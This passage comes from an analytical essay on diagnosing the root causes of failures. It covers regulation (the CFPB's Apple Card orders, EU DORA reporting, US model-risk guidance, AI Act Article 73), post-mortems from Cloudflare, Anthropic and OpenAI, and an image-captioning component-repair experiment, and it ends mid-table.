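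The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) released Apple from these duties on 22 September 2025, four years early, and waived any alleged non-compliance. The order gives no reasons and does not mention whether the CFPB had traced the customers. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* describes the termination as one of a series of early closures ahead of expected staff cuts, so it is poor evidence that the findings were wrong.

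The order with Goldman appears to still be in force. The CFPB's case page, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, showed no notice of termination in July 2026, and the order would normally run until at least October 2029. Goldman Sachs (2026) announced in January that Chase would take over the card in about 24 months, and in November Chase was still preparing to do so, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* (2026).

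Goldman must get Chase to agree in writing to comply with the parts of the order that apply to Chase, including the deadlines for answering disputes. The duty to test material changes to dispute handling before making them binds only Goldman, and Apple's equivalent duty has already ended. Once Chase takes over, neither order will require Apple or Chase to run that test before changing how disputes pass between them.

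## The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act: a legal duty to find root causes

The Apple Card orders applied to two companies, and only after customers had lost out. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, gives banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues a standing legal duty to look for the causes of their technology failures. Since 17 January 2025, each firm has had to record every incident related to information and communication technology and have procedures for identifying, documenting and addressing root causes. The Act does not define "root cause", so in practice each firm decides how far to trace the causes of a failure.

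Some of the Act's other duties should make root causes easier to find. Firms must map how their systems depend on each other, list the processes that rely on outside suppliers, and record, test and verify every change to their systems. A firm that did all this would have fewer of the unrecorded dependencies that Sculley and colleagues describe, at least among its own systems.

### Which incidents count as major

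Firms have to report only major incidents to their regulator, and they classify incidents themselves. They consider the clients and transactions affected, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses, the importance of the service and the cost. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. In general, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's clients or shutting down a critical service for more than two hours. DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, an unofficial guide, lists others, including a duration of more than 24 hours and repeated complaints from different clients.

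### One incident against the clock

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets three deadlines for reporting a major incident. The initial notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

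Suppose that on Tuesday 3 March 2026, staff at the invented bank notice that it is refusing every online loan applicant. They close the service while they look for the fault.

| Time | What happens | What the bank believes about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March, 10:00 | Staff notice the refusals | Unknown |
| 13:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | Incomes from the data company are blank |
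| 16:00 | It sends the initial notification, an hour before the deadline | A fault at the data company |
| Friday 6 March, 16:00 | It sends the intermediate report, at the deadline | The bank's own access key to the data had expired |
| Tuesday 7 April, noon | Deadline for the final report | Renewal reminders went to someone who had left, and the risk model read a blank as zero income |

The final report would be due on 6 April, but that is Easter Monday, so the bank has until noon on the next working day. Banks do not get this extra time for the first two reports.

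The bank's first answer about the cause was wrong, but this does little harm because the initial notification must include information about the incident's origin only "where available", and the bank must update its earlier answers as it learns more. A less obvious weakness is that the deadline depends on when the bank itself classifies the incident as major. If the bank takes three days to do so, the initial notification is due four hours after that decision, and the 24-hour limit no longer applies.

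### Twenty-eight boxes

Firms describe causes in the final report, using the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025). They select one or more of five broad causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external event. They then choose from 28 narrower causes, such as unclear responsibilities or software configuration. For some process failures, a further list includes change management, error handling and insufficient software testing.

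Firms can select several boxes on the form, so they do not have to name a single cause. If Knight had filled it in, it could have selected human error for the technician's omission, system failure for the software configuration, and process failure for its change management. All three would have been accurate, but a regulator who read only the boxes would not know that a reused flag had reactivated a disused function.

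The free-text fields are more useful for diagnosis. The firm must describe the sequence of events and all the underlying reasons, and explain how each repair addresses the root causes found. Only the instructions on malicious actions call for a description of the investigation behind the findings. For an ordinary fault, the bank can write that an expired key caused the refusals without stating whether anyone reran the applications with a valid one.

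The Act also requires an internal review after any major incident that disrupts the firm's core activities. The review must analyse the causes, identify improvements, and determine whether staff followed procedures and whether their actions worked, including how quickly they responded to alerts and how good the forensic analysis was. Allspaw would probably also ask why each action made sense to the person who took it, a question the Act leaves out.

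### Reaching the suppliers

The Act calls the data company an "ICT third-party service provider" if it supplies the bank with a continuing digital or data service. Their contract must then require the data company to help the bank when an incident involves that service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank and its regulator inspect and audit the data company, and require it to report developments that could materially affect the service.

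That reporting term might have saved the nurse's loan. But it works only if the data company recognises that a switch from gross to net income is material, and the company did not know what the bank's model needed.

Every firm also keeps a register of its ICT contracts. European regulators use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system, and they have designated a first group. A lead overseer can demand documents from these suppliers, inspect their premises and make recommendations. It can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information, but not on one that rejects a recommendation.

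An investigator can still run out of evidence in several places:

- The register lists contracts and services, whereas the nurse's fault lay in the meaning of one data field.
- A supplier can offer an alternative form of assurance if an audit would affect its other customers' rights.
- The bank has no contract with its supplier's suppliers, and must rely on what the supplier arranged with them.
- If a major incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must tell them about it and about the steps it has taken, but not what caused it.

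The act's definition of an incident may also exclude the income error. It covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its data or services. The error affected many applicants for more than a day, so it could have met the thresholds for a major incident. But it is much less clear that a supplier's deliberate change of definition compromises "security", and no reporting deadline would start to run until somebody at the bank noticed the problem.

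### The first official figures

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's supervisory bodies for banking, insurance and markets, counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025. More than 60% were at banks and other credit institutions. Firms attributed them to the following causes:

| Broad cause selected by the firm | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
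| System failure or malfunction | 50% |
| External event | 32% |
| Process failure | 19% |
| Human error | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because firms could select several causes. Failures at third parties, including technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure operators, accounted for 29% of the incidents. In these cases, important evidence probably lay outside the firm that had to explain the failure.

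The figures are weaker evidence about the causes. Firms also reported each incident's type, and "system failure" made up 51% of the types, almost the same as its share of the causes. Some firms may have repeated the symptom as the cause, although the totals can't confirm this. "System failure" would fairly describe most outages, including ones that began with an untested change.

Firms can also report different causes for the same fault. On 27 February 2025 a storage component malfunctioned at TARGET Services, the central banks' payment and settlement systems, and stopped the main payment system for about ten hours. This was a hardware failure for the operator, but a bank that couldn't make payments would reasonably select "external event". Each seriously affected firm files its own report, so one fault can add dozens of incidents to the total. The share of external events therefore partly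 reflects how many customers a failed supplier had.

The European Supervisory Authorities acknowledge that they had only basic data checks in the first year and that some firms entered dates in fields meant for sums of money. They also left out about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025, roughly 600, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. These may well include many of the incidents that are hardest to diagnose. The share of process failures would rise from 19% to about 31% if all the omitted incidents were process failures, and fall to about 16% if none were.

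The published report gives totals only for the five broad causes. Readers therefore can't tell whether new software and configuration changes start as many outages at European banks as they did at Google, even though firms supply much of the necessary detail in their final reports.

### US guidance on model errors

DORA's reporting rules work best for failures that somebody notices, such as an outage. US bank regulators instead asked banks to look for errors in models that appear to be working.

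The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), widely known as SR 11-7, asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, to review each model at least once a year, and to log every change to its code. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Several of its requests amounted to root-cause analysis:

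- Check that data from outside suppliers remains accurate and consistent with the model's purpose.
- Find out why staff override a model's output, and whether their overrides improve the results.
- Compare forecasts with what happened, investigate significant misses, and decide whether they came from a missing factor, another error in the model's design or chance.

A bank that followed the first of these might have caught the change to after-tax income without waiting for a complaint.

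The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps validation, monitoring and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but drops the yearly review and the passage on overrides. When a model performs badly, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. The new text no longer specifically calls for them to investigate the causes of missed forecasts, so a bank could recalibrate a model to fit a faulty input without finding the fault.

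The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover the invented bank's 8% cut-off. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

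### Article 73 of the AI Act

Investigators can also destroy evidence while they look for a cause. Knight's engineers changed seven servers during their diagnosis. The EU has a rule about this for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission. Keeping a copy of the original system would be a more useful precaution, but the article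 does not require it.

The duty is narrower for banks. A provider already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules has to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance counts DORA among those rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance* (2025). A bank whose own credit model unlawfully disadvantaged women might therefore have to report under Article 73, while one whose model misread everybody's income probably would not. If the bank had bought the model, it would have to alert the provider, within 24 hours under the draft's interpretation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

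A 2026 amendment makes even this duty uncertain for now. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the obligations for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The provider of a credit model therefore probably has no enforceable duty under Article 73 until December 2027.

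### How deadlines affect diagnosis

A month is a short time for a difficult investigation. The SEC published its findings on Knight more than a year after the event, and the US authorities did not accuse Sarao until almost five years after the flash crash. A bank with a report due will be tempted to settle for the cause it has already found, particularly if a supplier is slow to answer. A deadline is another reason to stop investigating that has nothing to do with the accident, like those Leveson lists, and "external event" is an easy cause to choose when time runs out.

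The European Commission wrote that the time limits should balance regulators' need for speed with firms' need for time to gather complete and accurate information. Firms do not have to give root causes until the final report, and a firm that can't meet a deadline may report late if it warns the regulator in time and explains why. The Act itself requires the final report when the firm has completed its root-cause analysis, whether or not it has made its repairs.

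Without deadlines, many incidents might never be analysed. Once a service is running again, engineers have other work, logs expire and people forget what they saw. Even with a legal deadline, about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025 had no final report by early February. Some of those reports were not yet due, but the European Supervisory Authorities plan to help national regulators identify overdue cases in 2026, which suggests they expect to find some.

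Regulators could measure how often haste produces a wrong answer, which the published figures can't show. Firms have to indicate in the initial notification whether an incident came from a third party, and they can correct that answer later. Regulators could count how often it changed between the initial and final reports to see how reliable early diagnoses are. Independent investigators could then re-examine a sample of final reports after a year to see how many of the stated causes were correct.

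Strict time limits make the most sense for notifying regulators and preserving evidence, because neither depends on knowing the cause. They make less sense for the diagnosis, where a provisional answer after a month would do less harm if the firm had to revisit it. The reporting timetable ends with the final report. It sets no deadline for the bank's engineers to correct what they reported in April if they discover in June that the data company had also been sending blank incomes for a reason of its own.

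## Cloudflare and Anthropic, 2025: two company post-mortems

Under DORA, a bank sends its final report to a regulator, and the public sees only totals. Some technology companies publish post-mortems with much more detail than DORA's 28-box form allows. Two from late 2025 describe very different failures. Cloudflare's network began returning error pages to visitors across the internet, and its engineers at first suspected an attack. Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for about a month, and the company's tests did not detect the problem.

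### A feature file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to give each request a bot score, which websites can use to keep bots out. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to predict whether a person or a program sent a request. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. Cloudflare sends each version to its whole network at once because bots change tactics quickly.

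Cloudflare (2025) published its account on 18 November, the day of the outage. The failure developed in four steps (all times are UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of a second set of tables, which hold the underlying data. They wanted finer control over what each user's queries could do.
2. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database it meant. It had always received one list. Now it also received columns from the second set, so the file contained duplicate features.
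3. The software that runs the model had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit.
4. Cloudflare's newer proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, did not handle the resulting error. It crashed, and visitors got an error page.

The query had an undeclared dependency on the old permissions. The outage would not have happened if the query had named its database, if a check had rejected the oversized file, or if the proxy had kept using the previous file. Cloudflare's planned repairs focused on the last two. The company would check files it generates as strictly as files from customers, and review how each part of the proxy behaves after an error. This is a sensible place to stop tracing causes, because these repairs also protect against bad files with other causes.

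Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling would have raised the number of features from 60 to only 120, well under the limit of 200. To exceed the limit, the number must have more than tripled. The diagnosis is still convincing because restoring an old file ended the outage, but readers can't work out how large a limit would have prevented it.

### Why the engineers suspected an attack

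The database runs on many machines, and the permissions change reached them gradually. When the query ran on an updated machine, it produced a bad file and the network failed until a later run on a machine without the update produced a good one. With a third of the machines updated, for example, the network might fail for five minutes, work for ten and then fail again. Once every machine had the new permissions, the network stayed down.

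Engineers introduce changes gradually to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Here the gradual change made the fault harder to recognise, because the files were sent everywhere at once. An attacker can stop and start, but Cloudflare notes that it is very unusual for an internal error to repeatedly resolve itself.

Other evidence also suggested an attack. The team first investigated high traffic and errors at Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products rely on. A series of very large attacks had recently flooded networks with traffic. Then Cloudflare's status page went down too. The page is hosted by another company and does not depend on Cloudflare's systems, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both.

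The status page had failed by coincidence, but the inference was reasonable. Suppose that the engineers had put the chance of an attack at 30%. Suppose also that an attacker would take down the status page one time in ten, and that it would otherwise fail during the same hour one time in a thousand. The failure is then 100 times more likely if there is an attack:

30 : 70 becomes (30 × 100) : 70, or a 98% chance of an attack

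The figure of one in a thousand is the weak point, because a big outage could also make a status page fail by sending many people to it at once. If that happens in one of every twenty big outages, the failure is only twice as likely under an attack as without one, and the chance of an attack rises to just 46%. Cloudflare does not explain why the page failed, so outsiders cannot tell which calculation is more accurate. In either case, the engineers needed to consider how often the page would fail without an attack, as well as how well an attack would explain the failure.

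| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and staff start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the proxy, and errors fall |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
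| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out, and a test with an old file succeeds |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The strongest evidence came from the test at 14:24, when the engineers changed the file and the failure disappeared. Cloudflare doesn't say what turned their attention from an attack to the file before 13:37. The switch at 13:05 may have helped, since service improved when they changed the proxy but not the traffic. They could also have compared the times of the failures with the five-minute schedule for new files, which an attacker would have no reason to follow.

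Cloudflare's engineers, like Knight's, went back to older software before they understood the fault. This time it helped, because the older proxy failed less severely. But Cloudflare's debugging tools attach extra information to every unhandled error, and there were so many errors that this used up processor time and slowed the network. Cloudflare has since promised to stop error reports from overwhelming its systems, and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere. Such a switch, like a rule for disconnecting Knight's router, would let engineers stop the damage before they finish diagnosing the fault.

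### Wrong scores from the older proxy

Cloudflare was still moving customers from the older proxy to the newer one. When the older proxy received the bad file, it kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which websites' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Websites on the older proxy that blocked bots therefore turned away many real people, while those that did not use the score were unaffected.

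An investigator who counted only error pages would have thought the older proxy was working properly. A shop that used it might have seen a working website and an unexplained fall in orders. The same bad file caused error pages in one program and scores of zero in the other because their developers had handled the error differently. Zero was a poor choice because it looks like a real score. The invented bank's risk model had the same flaw when it treated a blank income as zero. A value that clearly meant "no score" would have let each website decide whether to admit people without one.

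### Three faults in Claude

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse without any change to the model file. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and runs it on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In April 2024, after complaints that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton answered that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that he did not "see anywhere where drift could happen", in a comment reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024). His answer may have been correct at the time.

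The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

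The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a wrong configuration on its TPU servers that corrupted the output. A model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

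The third fault did the opposite and removed the most likely token. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and it should have made mistakes only with improbable ones. On TPUs, a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives Paris a 90% chance, Lyon 6% and Nice 4%. If Paris is removed, Lyon's chance rises to 60% and Nice's to 40%, so the answer will be wrong whichever the model picks.

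This fault had been present for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token when randomness was set to zero, and they added a workaround. They later found that the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so two steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. As in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues describe, improving one part of the system made the overall results worse.

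| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August, with rollbacks from 4 September | Not published |

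The routing fault was worse for some users than these percentages suggest. Routing was "sticky", so once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% at Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% at Google.

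### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tests its models with benchmarks and safety evaluations. Its engineers also spot-check the models and release each change to a small group first. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A rough calculation shows how noise could hide the routing fault. Suppose that a correct server answers 80% of test questions correctly and a wrong one 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. At the 16% peak, it falls by 3.2 points. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error (the typical variation due to chance) is:

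√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points

Even the peak drop would be less than two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Anthropic would need about 250,000 questions to detect the drop of 0.16 points. It could detect the fault with far fewer questions by testing each group of servers separately, because the wrong servers would score 20 points lower than the others. The test would also have to run on the servers that customers use. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

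Anthropic also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent makes a syntax error but fixes it after running the code, it will still pass a test that checks only the final program. But the user has waited longer and watched the agent make a mistake it would not normally make.

### Contradictory complaints

On 30 August, a Sonnet 4 user could have run into any of the three faults. One person might have had a whole conversation on the wrong server, another might have seen a few Thai characters, and a third might have seen an oddly chosen word, while most people noticed nothing. Together, the complaints looked like random variation and did not point to a single cause. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change because they had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

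Overlap also makes a successful repair look like a failed one. Suppose Anthropic was receiving 1,200 complaints a day, 200 of them from corrupted output, and the total normally varied by 250 from day to day. Correcting the corruption would reduce the total to about 1,000, a drop within the normal variation. Engineers would see the effect much more clearly by counting only complaints about foreign characters, which should fall almost to zero.

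Reruns were also unreliable, because the compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If a prompt fails in 5% of runs, an engineer has to run it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

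Anthropic's privacy and security controls also kept engineers from the examples they needed to find or reproduce the faults, a part of the post-mortem that Willison (2025) highlighted in *Anthropic*. To protect users, the controls limit when staff can see conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The conversations engineers could see came from people who had noticed and reported a problem, so errors that users mistook for correct answers would be under-represented.

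OpenAI found a partial solution that autumn, when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. Users still chose which conversations to report, but each report was now much more useful. The team also removed more than 60 optional settings to reduce the number of possible causes, and compared its evaluation results across hardware types.

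The Codex team found several small faults but no large one. The small faults included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate when it summarised a long conversation repeatedly, and more users were having such conversations. This explanation is plausible, but an investigation that had missed one large cause might have ended with a similar list. The team also published what it had ruled out, such as web search and two months of changes to its prompts, which made its conclusion more credible.

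### Two opposite mistakes in diagnosis

Cloudflare's engineers briefly treated two unrelated events, the outage and the failure of the status page, as parts of one attack. At Anthropic, three faults produced what looked like one vague decline.

| | Cloudflare | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Error pages | Complaints that resembled ordinary variation |
| Time from first effects to investigation | 4 minutes | About three weeks |
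| Time from first effects to main repair | About 3 hours | 30 days, for the routing fault |
| Test of the diagnosis | Restore the old file and watch the errors stop | Undo each change and look for a fall in one kind of complaint |

A wrong theory does less harm when a failure is immediately obvious, because engineers can test the next theory within minutes. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case in which an incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other services on 25 July 2026 for 51 minutes, then for another 34 minutes about an hour and a half later. When a failure is subtle, engineers may need days of data to tell whether a repair worked, and other changes will have gone live by then.

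### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months after its first post-mortem, Anthropic published another about falling quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
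- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic corrected the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The repairs it announced in 2025 were mainly for the systems that run the model, which it says were unaffected this time. Staff also had trouble reproducing the deletion bug, even in versions built for the public, because an unrelated internal experiment and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, as OpenAI had done for Codex the previous October.

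The deletion bug probably also caused a second complaint that seemed unrelated. Deleting the reasoning stopped the system from reusing stored work from earlier turns, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. In 2025, by contrast, several faults had looked like one problem.

Anthropic found the harmful instruction with an ablation test. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, and on one of these the instruction had reduced performance by 3%. Testing many lines on many evaluations will sometimes produce a difference that large by chance. This result is more convincing than most because the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

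Anthropic had corrected the first two changes by 10 April and did not make the third until 16 April, so none of the three explains complaints made between those dates by people using the latest version. Those complaints may have come from ordinary variation or from another cause.

### What a company can establish about itself

Companies have the best access to evidence about their own failures. Cloudflare published the faulty query and the code that crashed, and Anthropic published code that reproduces the compiler fault. Outside engineers can therefore check that these faults would have happened as described, which nobody can do with the SEC's account of Knight's rollback. Admissions that embarrass a company, such as the ones Anthropic made about its evaluations, are also fairly credible.

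Outsiders can check a failure that produces visible errors more easily than one that does not. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, measured the Cloudflare outage from outside. It recorded a start at about 11:30 and errors typical of failing servers rather than broken connections, which supports Cloudflare's account of when the outage began and what kind of failure it was. But ThousandEyes cites Cloudflare's review for the root cause, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence about the feature file. Cloudflare's post-mortem puts the start at both 11:20 and 11:28, which makes the main outage about three hours long, but a plan that Cloudflare published in December gives "approximately two hours and ten minutes". The shorter figure may leave out the periods when the network recovered.

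Only Anthropic could measure what share of requests its faults affected, and it also chose how to express the share affected. For the routing fault, 0.8% of requests, 16% of requests in the worst hour and 30% of Claude Code users are all accurate figures, but they give very different impressions of how serious it was.

A company can't easily prove that its list of faults is complete, either. Anthropic first announced a problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). On its status page, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), the company added two more faults on 9 September and reported on 12 September that one of them also affected another model. The page described the routing fault as resolved on 9 September, but the post-mortem shows that the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own systems until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. None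 of this suggests bad faith, since Anthropic was publishing what it knew at each stage, but anyone who treated an early account as final would have been wrong.

Statements about motives are the hardest to check. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The three bugs are good evidence that bugs lowered quality, but they don't rule out other causes. The 2026 case shows that such statements also depend on what "quality" means. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make answers faster, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. It told users about the change and let them reverse it. The change is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, because the model itself stayed the same. But a user whose coding agent had become less capable might not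 see the difference. Fortune (2026) reported that users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response.

Promised repairs need testing too. On 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first outage, Cloudflare had another global outage that affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work that "would have avoided" both outages. The company could test the claim about the first outage by sending the oversized file of 18 November through a copy of its current network and publishing the result.

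## The image-captioning experiment: testing components by repairing them

Cloudflare's engineers confirmed their diagnosis by restoring an earlier file that worked. That test needs a good version of the suspect component. If the component has always been mediocre, engineers would have to build a better one just to learn whether it was worth building. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used a cheaper method. They paid people to correct one component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, and measured how much the final result improved.

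The system they studied writes captions for photographs. It has three components:

1. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, each with a confidence score. It knows 1,000 words.
2. A language model turns those words into 500 likely sentences, without access to the picture.
3. A reranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best match.

The researchers drew 1,000 images at random from MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs with human-written captions, and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers repaired the detector by adding missing objects and activities to its list and removing wrong ones. They repaired the language model by marking sentences that made no sense or read badly, which the researchers then deleted. They repaired the reranker by choosing the best captions from its top ten. The later components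 then ran again, and workers rated the new caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5. The full set of repairs and ratings cost at most $1,850.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

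The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to be a better target for repair than the reranker. Earlier researchers had replaced parts of image-recognition systems with people to find the weakest part. Nushi and colleagues instead tested specific repairs that engineers might build.

The gains depend on the repair as well as on the component. Workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but could not write better ones, so the gain of only 1.5 points from repairing it doesn't mean that it was nearly perfect. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten, and no reranker could have fixed those. Nushi and colleagues also say that the language model limited the gains from improving the detector. The workers made better corrections than any software was likely to make, so a new reranker would probably gain less than 15.8 points.

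### Repairs that made captions worse

Correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A net loss of seven captions in 1,000 could easily be chance, but individual images show how a correction can do harm. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers cut the list to the correct words, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. With other corrected lists, it produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

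Another caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Correcting any one of these three components might have kept the blender out of the caption.

It is hard to say which component was at fault because the correct behaviour for each depends on what the others do. The detector should include doubtful words if the reranker takes their low scores into account, since some of the words will be correct, but should leave them out if the reranker ignores the scores. Quality is also a matter of degree. A list may have eight good words and two bad ones, and how much the bad ones matter depends on the next component.

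Sculley and colleagues treat this kind of entanglement as technical debt. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that improving a model can make a system worse even after engineers have retrained every component that depends on it. For example, a model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in the same way. A second model that uses its output to identify breeds then lacks the information it needs, and retraining cannot recover it. Wu and colleagues also found such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

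The captioning totals show little sign of entanglement. The gains from repairing each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing all three together. Some repairs may still have helped each other while others interfered, with the effects cancelling out. Nushi and colleagues point out that testing the components in pairs would help settle this, but their published results cover only five of the eight possible combinations and include no pairs.

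### One hundred wrong refusals

An invented example shows how much the missing pairs can matter. Suppose that the bank finds 100 loan applications it should have approved. The income estimator reports some incomes too low, and the policy rule wrongly refuses anyone who has moved house in the past year. The bank reruns all 100 applications with each component repaired, then with both:

| Reason for the refusal | Applications | Estimator repaired | Rule repaired | Both repaired |
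|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 10 | 10 corrected | None | 10 corrected |
| Rule only | 20 | None | 20 corrected | 20 corrected |
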